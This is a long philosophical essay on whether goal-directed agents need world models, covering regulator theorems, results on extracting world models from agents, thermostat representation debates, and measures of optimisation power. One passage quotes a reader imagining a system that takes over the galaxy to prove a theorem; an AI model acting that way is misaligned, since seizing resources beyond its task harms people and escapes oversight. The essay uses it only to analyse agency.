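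A chess program combines control with selection. It has one attempt at each game, but it picks its moves by searching through possible continuations on a model of the board. So one can judge it both by how good its chosen move is according to the model and by how well it does in the game. A program with a faulty model might always choose the best move according to that model and still keep losing. An account of goals must allow for this, because an agent that fails through misjudgement still has its goal. Demski is unsure whether selection and control are two types of object or two ways of analysing the same object, since one can analyse most systems either way.

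### Seeking what does not exist

In 1595 Walter Raleigh sailed to South America to look for El Dorado, a city of gold that did not exist. He could not stand in any relation to El Dorado, and no signals came from it, so Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition implies that he had either no purpose or a different one from the one he announced. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in 1959 and called it the problem of the missing goal-object.

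The difficulty is worse for accounts based on attractors, because they don't allow a system to have a target that it has no tendency to reach. If a ball rolls along a flat plain and comes to a stop, nothing about the ball makes it true that a valley was its target. A world model solves the problem easily, because it can represent things that don't exist. Raleigh believed there was a golden city up the river in Guiana, and he could steer his ships by that belief whether or not the city existed.

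*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a related point about someone searching for misplaced car keys. Past experience guides the search, rather than the future event of finding the keys. So the search can go on in the same way if the keys have fallen down a drain, since the person's memories of them are unaffected.

Defenders of attractors can't distinguish Raleigh from the ball by saying that he would have reached El Dorado if it had existed, because the ball would also have rolled to the bottom of a valley if there had been one. Some goals don't even allow such a conditional, because there are no circumstances in which they would be achieved. For centuries people were clearly trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass, until a proof in 1882 showed that nobody could.

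This seems to be the strongest reason for looking inside the agent, but it doesn't establish the full model condition. It shows that something in the agent must stand for the outcome it seeks, but not that the agent must predict the results of its actions. A missile with a stored picture of a ship could circle an empty sea, comparing what it detects with the picture, without predicting anything.

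The case that steering requires prediction has to rest on how an agent chooses means, and so on Altair's argument that an agent needs a model to succeed across many environments. But a mouse could succeed in two different mazes by following the rule "left if the walls are white, right if they are black". To exclude such rules, one would need a proof that good steering requires more than following them.

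### Good regulators and internal models

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made the best-known attempt at such a proof in their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Imran Thobani explains what this Good Regulator Theorem actually establishes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A system is in some state S, a regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as it can. They conclude that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

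The proof starts with a good regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system with different actions. These actions must all lead to the same outcome, or the outcome would vary more than necessary. The regulator can therefore always choose the same one without doing worse, and its response is then a function of the system's state. In this sense the regulator "models" the system.

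As Thobani points out, this shows at most that some good regulator has this form, not that all do. Low entropy is also a strange standard for a good regulator. Harwood relays the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would be excellent by this standard.

The more serious problem is how little "model" means here. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator then holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. It does its job perfectly, and its angle is a function of where the hole is, because a constant counts as a function. But nobody would say a putter stuck at 63 degrees models the location of the hole.

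In the 1970s control theorists developed a more demanding result, the Internal Model Principle. It concerns a controller that keeps something steady by responding to a source of disturbances. For example, to silence a constant hum, noise-cancelling headphones must keep producing an opposite wave even when the ear hears nothing and there is no error left to correct. So something in them has to reproduce the rhythm of the hum.

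Thobani discusses a general version of the principle by W. M. Wonham, which makes four assumptions:

- The state of the disturbance fixes the states of the controller and the thing it controls.
- The controller's full history reveals the state in which the disturbance started.
- The system eventually settles into good states and stays there.
- The controller receives outside information only through an error signal, so it runs by its own rule once there is no error.

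Different states of the disturbance therefore always go with different states of the controller, and the controller's sequence of states mirrors the disturbance's. A putter at a constant angle fails this test whenever the hole moves.

Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. The terrain is the disturbance, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. He stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one until a change falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat (for example, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0). Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states mirror the terrain's, and all four assumptions hold. But the spring predicts nothing. Its length carries information about the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, and nobody could take it off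 the bicycle and use it to simulate the bumps ahead.

One could amend the principle to require that the disturbance not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also emits radiation in regular patterns, which serve as a clock. The rock's location and clock together are enough to work out the height of the current wave, so one can group the rock's states in a way that mirrors the waves. This is a better example of a mapping the system itself doesn't use than of a useless one, since anyone who could read the clock could tell the wave's height from the rock's location and whether the count was odd or even. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to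 guide its behaviour.

Some researchers still build on the older theorem. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, treat it as a tool for designing AI systems. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between the states of the regulator and those of the system, which is much more than the original proof establishes.

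Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that a model may be trivial and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. They count something as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that internal state while things go well. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with what the regulator does and senses.

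Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. A detective has many internal states, and the same procedure assigns beliefs that change as the detective finds clues and rules out suspects. The theorem holds for both, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. So if having a goal requires a model in this sense, the requirement excludes nothing that regulates successfully. The detective differs from the doorstop in how much the assigned beliefs depend on its internal state.

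### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A doorstop does not satisfy this definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues ask what an outsider could learn about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good at many goals.

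They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent knows exactly which state it is in, chooses its actions without randomness, and takes goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

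Their Theorem 1 covers any depth above 1. It states that such a policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens on half of all pushes. An experimenter asks the agent to push it ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If r is 4, the first outcome has a probability of about 0.38 and the second about 0.62. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to pick the likelier outcome, because 0.38 is less than nine tenths of 0.62. If r is 5, the probabilities swap and so does the agent's choice. The value of r at which the agent switches shows roughly how often the door opens, and more pushes make the estimate more precise.

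For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound at depth 11 is √(0.5 ÷ 9), or about 0.24. This is a poor estimate, since the estimated probability could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101 the bound falls to about 0.075. Greater depth can even compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so for all goals up to depth 1,001, the bound is about 0.07.

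But if the transition is rare, with a probability of 0.01, the error bound for a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent may therefore never have learned that the transition can happen. So a good agent needs an accurate model of common events but can be ignorant of rare ones.

The theorem does not yield a world model for agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better theorem could. Such a myopic agent tries to reach a certain state with its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, the agent should push, whether pushing works nine times in ten or once in ten. No procedure could therefore narrow down the transition probabilities from its choices. An agent can be perfect at its task without needing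 a world model in this sense.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. It therefore seems to work on agents that are only good on average.

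### Later results

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The agent also only needs to be good at choices between two sequences of subgoals, a much smaller class of goals than Richens and colleagues assumed.

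More surprisingly, the result holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals in the proof concern the actual states, and an agent can achieve them by moving at random for long enough. It only has to work out which of two options random movement is more likely to satisfy, and it may succeed without ever finding out that it has. The result fails if the goals concern the agent's observations instead, because an agent to which everything looks the same can then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if quick successes counted for more than slow ones.

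*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption of all-round competence too. It proves that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal, deterministic agent that responds only to the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which concerns a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. But it suggests that real agents model some parts of their world accurately and others poorly.

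Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. In the example with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound is about 0.083 at depth 11 and 0.037 at depth 101, compared with 0.24 and 0.075 for the older bound. But part of their bound doesn't shrink with depth, so the older bound is tighter in this example beyond a depth of about 530. Their procedure checks its estimate against the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent understands a transition only if the examiner already knows that probability. For transitions that fail the check, the agent's behaviour doesn't determine an accurate model.

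An agent may not need many goals to carry some information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural and consider an agent that maximises a single reward. They start from complete ignorance about the environment, treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With N states and m actions, m^N policies assign one action to each state. By symmetry, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/m^N of the possibilities, which provides exactly N × log2 m bits of information about the environment.

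In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model has to specify 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is a very small part of it. The figure is the same for any reward that makes some states better than others. It is also the same for a planner and for a list of 20 memorised actions. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form any internal model takes.

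Other work looks at more than an agent's choices. *Model-free* agents learn which actions lead to reward without a component designed to predict the environment. Many store Q-values, which estimate how much reward will eventually follow from each action. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes how to extract a world model from these values. In one experiment, the agents controlled a simulated arm and trained on only four goals. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. A new policy trained entirely inside an extracted model also came close to optimal. The correlation comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show that better models caused the better performance. Larger networks may have been better at both.

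### Whether the agent uses the model

Extracting a world model from a policy does not show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

An experimenter could extract an accurate world model even from a lookup table. The method needs the agent's answers to roughly n choices to estimate one transition probability. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If n is 100, a table of 200,000 answers would be enough for the method, together with stored directions for getting from any state to any other. Extracting the model would be like reconstructing part of a street map from a driver's memorised lists of turns. The table doesn't predict anything when it gives an answer, though whoever filled it in may have.

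Cifuentes notes that the number of goals up to a given depth grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover them all for long as depth increased. Harwood's argument about size therefore applies again. An agent that is competent across such a range must be calculating its answers somehow, and the most obvious way is to predict outcomes. Very general agents probably use models, then, but narrower agents could still succeed without them.

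Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by intervening on the agent. In AI systems that play board games, for example, they look for internal activity that seems to represent the positions of the pieces, alter it, and check whether the system then plays as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to prove that a model exists risks circularity, because the test presupposes an agent that would respond sensibly to the alteration. The objection has less force against using the test to show that the agent uses what it stores, because using stored information amounts to responding to such changes. Changing the twin robot's one prediction about what a shot does may change its response to every grid with a blue cell, whereas changing one row of the table changes the response to only one grid.

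So the model condition adds something to successful steering, and it also covers agents that the theorems leave out. Theorem 1 can recover how the environment actually works only because it assumes that the agent is successful. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof still holds if the agent merely does well by the standards of its own, possibly mistaken, model. The method then recovers the mistaken model, but it has to assume that the agent has one. Raleigh was mistaken about the feature of Guiana that mattered most to him, and he had no success from which anyone could have inferred a model. The evidence that he had one is that his false beliefs explain where he sailed.

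## Is representing the world all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

If having a goal requires a world model, doubts about whether something has a model are also doubts about whether it has a goal. The thermostat is a good test because it easily meets the account's other requirements. It favours some temperatures over others, depending on how its dial is set, and steers the room towards them. So whether it has a goal seems to depend on whether anything in it amounts to a model of the room.

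Many simple thermostats sense temperature with a strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as it warms. When the room cools, the strip bends back until it closes a switch that turns on the heater. Some people have regarded such a device as having beliefs, others as carrying a kind of map, and others as only a link in a chain of causes.

### Control without a model

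Richard Kennaway argues that a controller needs no model of what it controls, no knowledge of disturbances and no predictions. He thinks almost everyone gets this wrong when they first meet control theory. One common type of controller follows the rule

output = constant × (reference − perception)

Suppose a controller makes a heater warm a room by 2°C an hour for every degree the room is below 20°C. If the room loses 1°C an hour to the outside, it settles at 19.5°C, where the heater adds heat as fast as the room loses it. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles, the room settles at 19°C. The controller doesn't sense the window, and it stores no value for the heat loss or for the heater's effect on the room.

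Kennaway insists that any such knowledge stays with the designer. He also built a simulated six-legged robot that runs on 44 such controllers. It has no information about the terrain ahead, yet people who watch it go round the side of a hill to reach food tend to think it planned the route. Kennaway accepts that some controllers contain models, but he argues that success at control doesn't show that a controller contains one.

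Some readers replied that the thermostat must at least have an implicit model. Kennaway answered that "implicit" means nothing here and that one might as well call a hammer a model of a nail. One reader then proposed a definition under which a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two, meaning that knowing the controller's state allows a shorter description of the environment.

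Suppose the room is equally likely to be above or below the set temperature, and the thermostat's switch always matches. The switch then provides 1 bit of information about the room. If the switch is wrong one time in ten, it provides about 0.53 bits. If it is wrong 49 times in 100, it provides about 0.0003 bits, which is more than zero, so this nearly useless thermostat still has a model.

By this definition, almost everything has a model of something. A stone on the windowsill and the water in a vase both warm and cool with the room. The stone provides more information about the room's temperature than the switch does, because the stone's temperature can take many values, while a switch with two positions can never provide more than 1 bit. If the strip counts as part of the thermostat, the definition ranks the thermostat equal to the stone but no higher, although it was meant to explain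 what thermostats have in common with planners.

Kennaway's own definition is stricter. He says a model consists of signals inside the controller that are designed to relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. But the strip's shape corresponds to the room's temperature by design, so the thermostat seems to have a model with a single signal. One reader accepted this as a degenerate case of a model, just as a straight line is a degenerate case of a conic section. Kennaway can exclude the thermostat only by requiring more than one signal, and he doesn't argue for that requirement.

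### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he describes a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

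McCarthy considers an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a simple thermostat. But thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs describe all of them. Ascribing beliefs can also help people find faults. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

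One can accept the three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat and still agree with Kennaway that it predicts nothing, because all three are about the present and none concerns what the heater would do to the room. McCarthy does disagree with the optimisation-based account. He ascribes a goal to the thermostat even though it has no world model in the sense that account requires, because his test is whether the ascription is informative, not whether predictions guide the machine.

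### Detectors and maps

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks what a physical state has to do inside a system to function as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge, and showing that the state is useful isn't enough to meet it. Many philosophers have tried to explain what gives a representation its content, meaning what it is about, but Ramsey objects that this leaves open whether the state functions as a representation at all. He began to worry about this as a graduate student in the 1980s. When he asked how a neural network's nodes represented anything, people often shrugged and asked what else the nodes could be doing.

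A detector is a state that responds reliably to some condition and then affects other states. Ramsey thinks most detectors are relays that just pass on causes. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the example of a gun. If the firing pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this connection. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. The thermostat's strip connects the room's temperature to the heater in much the same way.

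Ramsey accepts maps and models as representations. He compares two driverless cars that can get through an S-shaped bend. One has rods that the walls push inwards, and each push turns the steering wheel away from the wall. The other has a rudder that moves along a groove shaped like the road, and its front wheels follow the rudder. The groove guides the car by resembling the road, so it does the job of a map, but the rods only react to the walls. The thermostat is like the car with the rods.

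Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a more detailed version of this view, which sets four conditions:

- The structure of the representation corresponds to the structure of what it represents.
- The system uses this correspondence to guide its actions.
- The system can use the representation when the thing represented is absent.
- The system can detect when the representation is wrong.

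A rat's brain seems to meet all four when the rat finds its way around. Certain cells fire at certain places, and the connections between them correspond to the distances between those places. The rat can plan a route to somewhere it can't currently see, and if the route fails, it can correct its map.

The thermostat seems to meet the first condition, since the strip bends further as the room gets warmer. It is less clear that the thermostat uses this correspondence. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who distinguish maps from mere detectors in *Structural representations* (2017), imagine a strip whose shape at 33° is more like its shape at 17° than its shape at 34°. If the builder connects each shape to the right switch position, the thermostat will work as well as before, whereas a rat whose map had similarly scrambled distances would get lost.

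An ordinary thermostat also fails the condition about absence, because the strip responds only to the air that is touching it now. As for error, suppose the thermostat turns the heating on at 20°C and off at 21°C, and a candle keeps it 5°C warmer than the rest of the room. The room will stay between 15°C and 16°C while the thermostat stays between 20°C and 21°C. McCarthy could say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is OK. But one could also say that it is right about its own temperature, and nothing in the thermostat settles whether it represents the room's temperature or its own. It is wrong by the standard of its design, since the designer wanted it to respond to the room, but it can't detect the mistake.

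These failures don't prove that the thermostat represents nothing. Lee and Calder consider their conditions sufficient for representation but allow that there may be other ways to represent.

### From a spring to a switch

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, argue that detectors and maps differ only in degree. They imagine a scale with a spring that gets a centimetre longer with each full gram of weight and doesn't move in between. Its length still corresponds to weight, though less finely than that of an ordinary spring. Another spring moves only with every two grams, another with every four, and so on. The last spring moves only once, when the weight reaches 100 kilograms. It is effectively a switch that detects heavy objects, but there was no step at which the springs stopped corresponding to weight.

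The same series could lead from a finely graded thermometer to a thermostat that only distinguishes cold from warm. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* also allows for such simple devices. It identifies structural representation with the kind found in liquid thermometers and analog clocks, many of which vary along only one dimension.

Nirshberg and Shapiro also have an answer to the scrambled strip. They imagine a four-by-four sheet of brain cells in which the middle four are on, forming a square. If all 16 cells were put in a single row, the square would no longer be visible, but a system that read each cell as standing for its old position would lose no information. Similarly, the scrambled strip may still correspond to temperature in the way that matters, given how the thermostat reads it.

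This reply makes correspondence easy to find, because a suitable way of reading the strip can supply the structure it lacks. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept that what a structure represents depends largely on how the system uses it. A rough map of one small town may also fit another town, an amusement park or an office floor, and it is a map of the first town because someone uses it that way. A bimetallic strip would bend the same way in a washing machine as in a thermostat, but it wouldn't keep a room warm.

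The springs don't establish the general conclusion. Each one is coarser than the one before, but they all respond only to the weight hanging from them now. Even an infinitely fine spring couldn't represent tomorrow's weight or detect an error in its reading. The series shows that there is no natural stopping point in how finely a structure corresponds to the world, but it leaves open whether reacting to something present differs sharply from using a stored map of something absent.

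### A smoke alarm that passes the test

Facchin agrees that detectors and maps have much in common, but concludes that neither meets Ramsey's challenge. He argues that some detectors satisfy all four conditions. Even if a thermostat's strip is scrambled, its states must occur in the same order as the temperatures they stand for. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot while the strip goes through the states for cold, then hot, then warm, the heater will do the wrong thing. So the thermostat does depend on a correspondence between two sequences. He finds the other features in simple robots, including one in which a noisy touch sensor that feeds its output back into itself can start a search for a target that is out of view.

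His main example is a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy, toxic fumes. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the alarm. Facchin adds a capacitor, which stores electrical energy while the fire burns and then releases it slowly. A longer fire produces more fumes and also stores more energy, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes remain. The sequence of charge levels corresponds to the sequence of fume levels and guides the alarm, although the device has no contact with the fumes. A timer also switches the alarm off unless a bimetallic strip detects heat, so the device can correct a false alarm.

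The capacitor now appears to meet every condition, but Facchin says it is just a battery that keeps a bell ringing. If it does meet them all, meeting them is not enough to make something a representation.

One could instead conclude that this capacitor is a very simple representation. Facchin resists this because anyone can understand the device completely without mentioning representation. But with enough patience, one could presumably understand a rat's brain as a chain of causes too, so this reason isn't sufficient. A better reason is that the alarm hardly meets the condition about error. It checks for a fire but not for fumes, so if the ventilation breaks down after a real fire, the capacitor will run out while the fumes are still there, and nothing in the device will detect the mistake.

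*Representation Re-construed* counts detectors as representations, but only in systems that people construe as organisms. On this view, a cell in a frog's eye that detects flies can represent them, while the metal strip in a thermostat represents nothing. This fits common usage, but it helps little with machines, since whether a chess program has a goal would depend on whether we construe it as an organism.

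For the question about goals, what the alarm can use the capacitor for matters more than whether the capacitor represents the fumes. A world model has to predict what would follow from an action. The capacitor tracks how much gas is probably left, but it contains no information about what would happen if the alarm rang for longer or someone opened a window. So even if the strip and the capacitor are both representations, neither is a world model.

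### Three ways to be a matter of degree

Prediction can be very simple as well. Imagine a thermostat that stores one extra number, the rate at which the heater warms the room. The number is 2°C an hour, the room is at 16°C, and the owner wants it at 20°C by seven in the morning. The thermostat divides the 4°C difference by the rate and starts the heater at five. If someone changes the stored number to 4, the thermostat starts the heater at six. It predicts one result of one action, and the prediction determines what it does.

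If modelling is a matter of degree, this thermostat might have a slight model and the rat a much fuller one. But "a matter of degree" can mean at least three things.

The claim that representing is a matter of degree may mean that its border is vague. Nobody can say exactly which lost hair makes a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. In the same way, there might be no exact point at which a controller acquires a model, although a stone clearly has none and a rat clearly has one. McCarthy wanted the criteria for belief to stay rather vague so that they would cover a family of cases. That vagueness alone doesn't imply that a thermostat has a small amount of belief.

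The claim that representing the world is a matter of degree may instead mean that any two systems can be compared on one scale, like temperature. Mutual information provides such a scale, but awkwardly, the stone scores at least as high on it as the thermostat. The error bound that Richens and colleagues proved could be another, but it measures how accurate a model is, and Raleigh's model of Guiana was just as much a model even though it included a city that didn't exist. A single scale also needn't make the border between representing and not representing vague. Temperature varies continuously, for example, but water at normal pressure has a definite freezing point.

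The remaining possibility is that there are several scales, and a system can be high on one and low on another. The table compares four systems on these scales.

| System | What it distinguishes | Does it work when the target is absent? | Does it predict the results of its actions? | Does it detect its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Too cold or warm enough | No | No | No |
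| Preheating thermostat | Temperatures, to the degree | Yes, for the morning's temperature | One result of one action | No |
| Smoke alarm with capacitor | Many levels of charge | Yes, for fumes it never touches | No | Some false alarms |
| Rat with a map | Many places and distances | Yes | Yes, for many routes | Yes |

The rat does best overall and the ordinary thermostat worst. But it is not obvious whether the preheating thermostat or the smoke alarm is closer to the rat, because the alarm can correct some of its mistakes while the thermostat can predict what its heater will do. Ranking them would require deciding how much each ability counts.

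Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, argues that models also differ in how closely they are tied to one subject. A simple thermostat's state is about room temperature only because of what the thermostat is connected to, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose one adds an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that the device can be told it is cold, and enough geography for it to infer the cold from being in Winnipeg in December. The device could also choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal reorganisation, and makes it more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which meaning suddenly appears.

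The evidence seems to favour measuring representation on several scales with vague borders. The springs vary in fineness without gaining any ability to predict, and the preheating thermostat predicts but can't detect its mistakes. Nirshberg and Shapiro's series is good evidence that one of these scales has no sharp break, but it can't show that a system higher on one scale is also higher on the others.

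### What follows for goals

If modelling is all-or-nothing, the optimisation-based account implies that every thermostat either has a goal or doesn't. The ordinary thermostat doesn't, and somewhere between it and the rat, a small change to the machinery produces a goal. If the border between modelling and not modelling is vague, the ordinary thermostat may still have no goal, but for some devices there is no fact about whether they have one. This is awkward in theory, but it doesn't affect clear cases such as the mouse and the stone.

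On the view that there is a single scale, it is natural to say that the thermostat has a goal to a slight degree. This is different from having a weak desire, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who would quite like a cup of tea has the goal of getting one as fully as someone who is desperate for it, but would give up less to get it. It is harder to say what it would be to have a goal only slightly. The fact that models come in degrees does not imply that goals do. The right to vote depends on age, which varies continuously, but a person either has that right or lacks it.

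Richard Ngo has developed the view that there are several scales in most detail. In *AGI safety from first principles*, which is about the risks of artificial general intelligence, he lists six traits of goal-directed agency:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
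- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by how good their outcomes would be.
- **Scale:** effects that are far away or in the distant future can change its choice.
- **Coherence:** its parts work together on the plan that it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum and offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. He thinks a calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congested roads, and it may have some of the others slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. Humans don't fully have every trait either, since they have internal conflicts and often follow rules regardless of the outcome.

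His list also shows that a system can model the world well without having a goal. Ngo imagines an advanced AI, trained to model physics or language, that understands the world very well but has no representation of itself or its outputs. In a table like the one above, it could score highly in every column about representation, except for predicting the results of its own actions, and still not aim at anything. A world model may be necessary for having a goal, but making the model more detailed doesn't produce a goal.

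Not all six traits seem to measure how much of a goal something has. A mouse can fully have the goal of getting the cheese in front of it, even though that goal is small in scale. One reader of Ngo's essay compared a system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking about it with a system that first takes over the galaxy and turns it into a computer. The second plans on a far larger scale and is more of an agent in Ngo's sense, but both may have the same goal of proving the theorem. Scale and planning seem to describe how an agent pursues its goal and what the goal covers. Consequentialism is closer to what the optimisation-based account needs, because it requires expected outcomes to affect what the agent does.

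### Drawing a line anyway

A property that comes in degrees can still have a useful threshold. Doctors commonly count a temperature of 38°C as a fever, although the body changes little between 37.9°C and 38°C. The threshold helps them decide whom to examine. Similarly, Ngo would classify something as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of his six traits, without requiring a perfect score on any.

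People choose where to set such a line, but their choice affects only how they classify a system. Someone repairing a boiler might set it low, as McCarthy did, because talking about what the thermostat believes and wants helps to locate the fault. Someone assessing a powerful AI system might set it higher, to pick out systems capable of long-term plans. One objection is that having a goal would then depend on the interests of whoever was asking. However, whether a thermostat stores the heater's rate, and whether changing that number would change when the heater starts, are facts about the thermostat.

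Some places to draw the line are also less arbitrary than others. On the optimisation-based account, goals work through predictions, which is a reason to draw the line where a prediction first affects what a system does. Ward (2026) proposes a comparable test for states that direct behaviour, which count as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours. A line at prediction would exclude the ordinary thermostat, the firing pin and Facchin's capacitor, however finely they responded to their surroundings. It would include the preheating thermostat, whose goal would concern only the temperature of one room at seven in the morning.

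## Narrow and cross-domain optimisers

Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but it couldn't play draughts or book a flight. A human chess player can do both. The score in bits for a chess game doesn't reflect this difference. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which means achieving a lot with few resources in many different kinds of situation.

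### Results relative to resources

If resources didn't count, the best way to optimise would usually be to try every possibility, as a reader of *Optimization* pointed out. Natural selection produced butterflies, which human engineers could not build when Yudkowsky was writing, but it needed an immense amount of trial and error. He expects that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs. He therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used.

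The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense. He wanted a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. A programmer's output, for instance, depends on her hours, computer, training and talent. With a production function, one can ask how much more she would produce with a faster computer if everything else stayed the same. Dividing her total output by her total resources doesn't separate the effects of these factors. Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people achieve unlikely things too.

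Yudkowsky's reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), concedes that the division is naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed. The reason is that the score is logarithmic. A 40-bit target is one outcome in about 1.1 trillion, so a mind that checked one random outcome per operation would have a better than even chance of hitting it in a trillion operations. An 80-bit target is one in about 1.2 × 10^24, so blind guessing would need, on average, about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

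But Yudkowsky doubts that a production function would do better. It suits interchangeable goods such as steel, but much of what a mind produces is information, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists can compare unlike goods by their market prices, but then they rely on the judgement of traders, who may be foolish. It is also hard to infer the relative values of goods from the mind itself. If a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processing power, memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be bad at using its processors. He would settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no ranking.

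Scores in bits can also mislead about how hard a task is. A reader compared two tasks that each require outputting ten million binary digits. One task is to make every digit differ from the one before it. Only two sequences do this, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other task is to write an audio file of a nice-sounding song. Far more sequences do that, so it scores fewer bits, although it seems to require much more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that alternating digits look easy because people immediately think of a short program that produces them. For a mind that could only guess at random and find out whether it had succeeded, the song would be easier.

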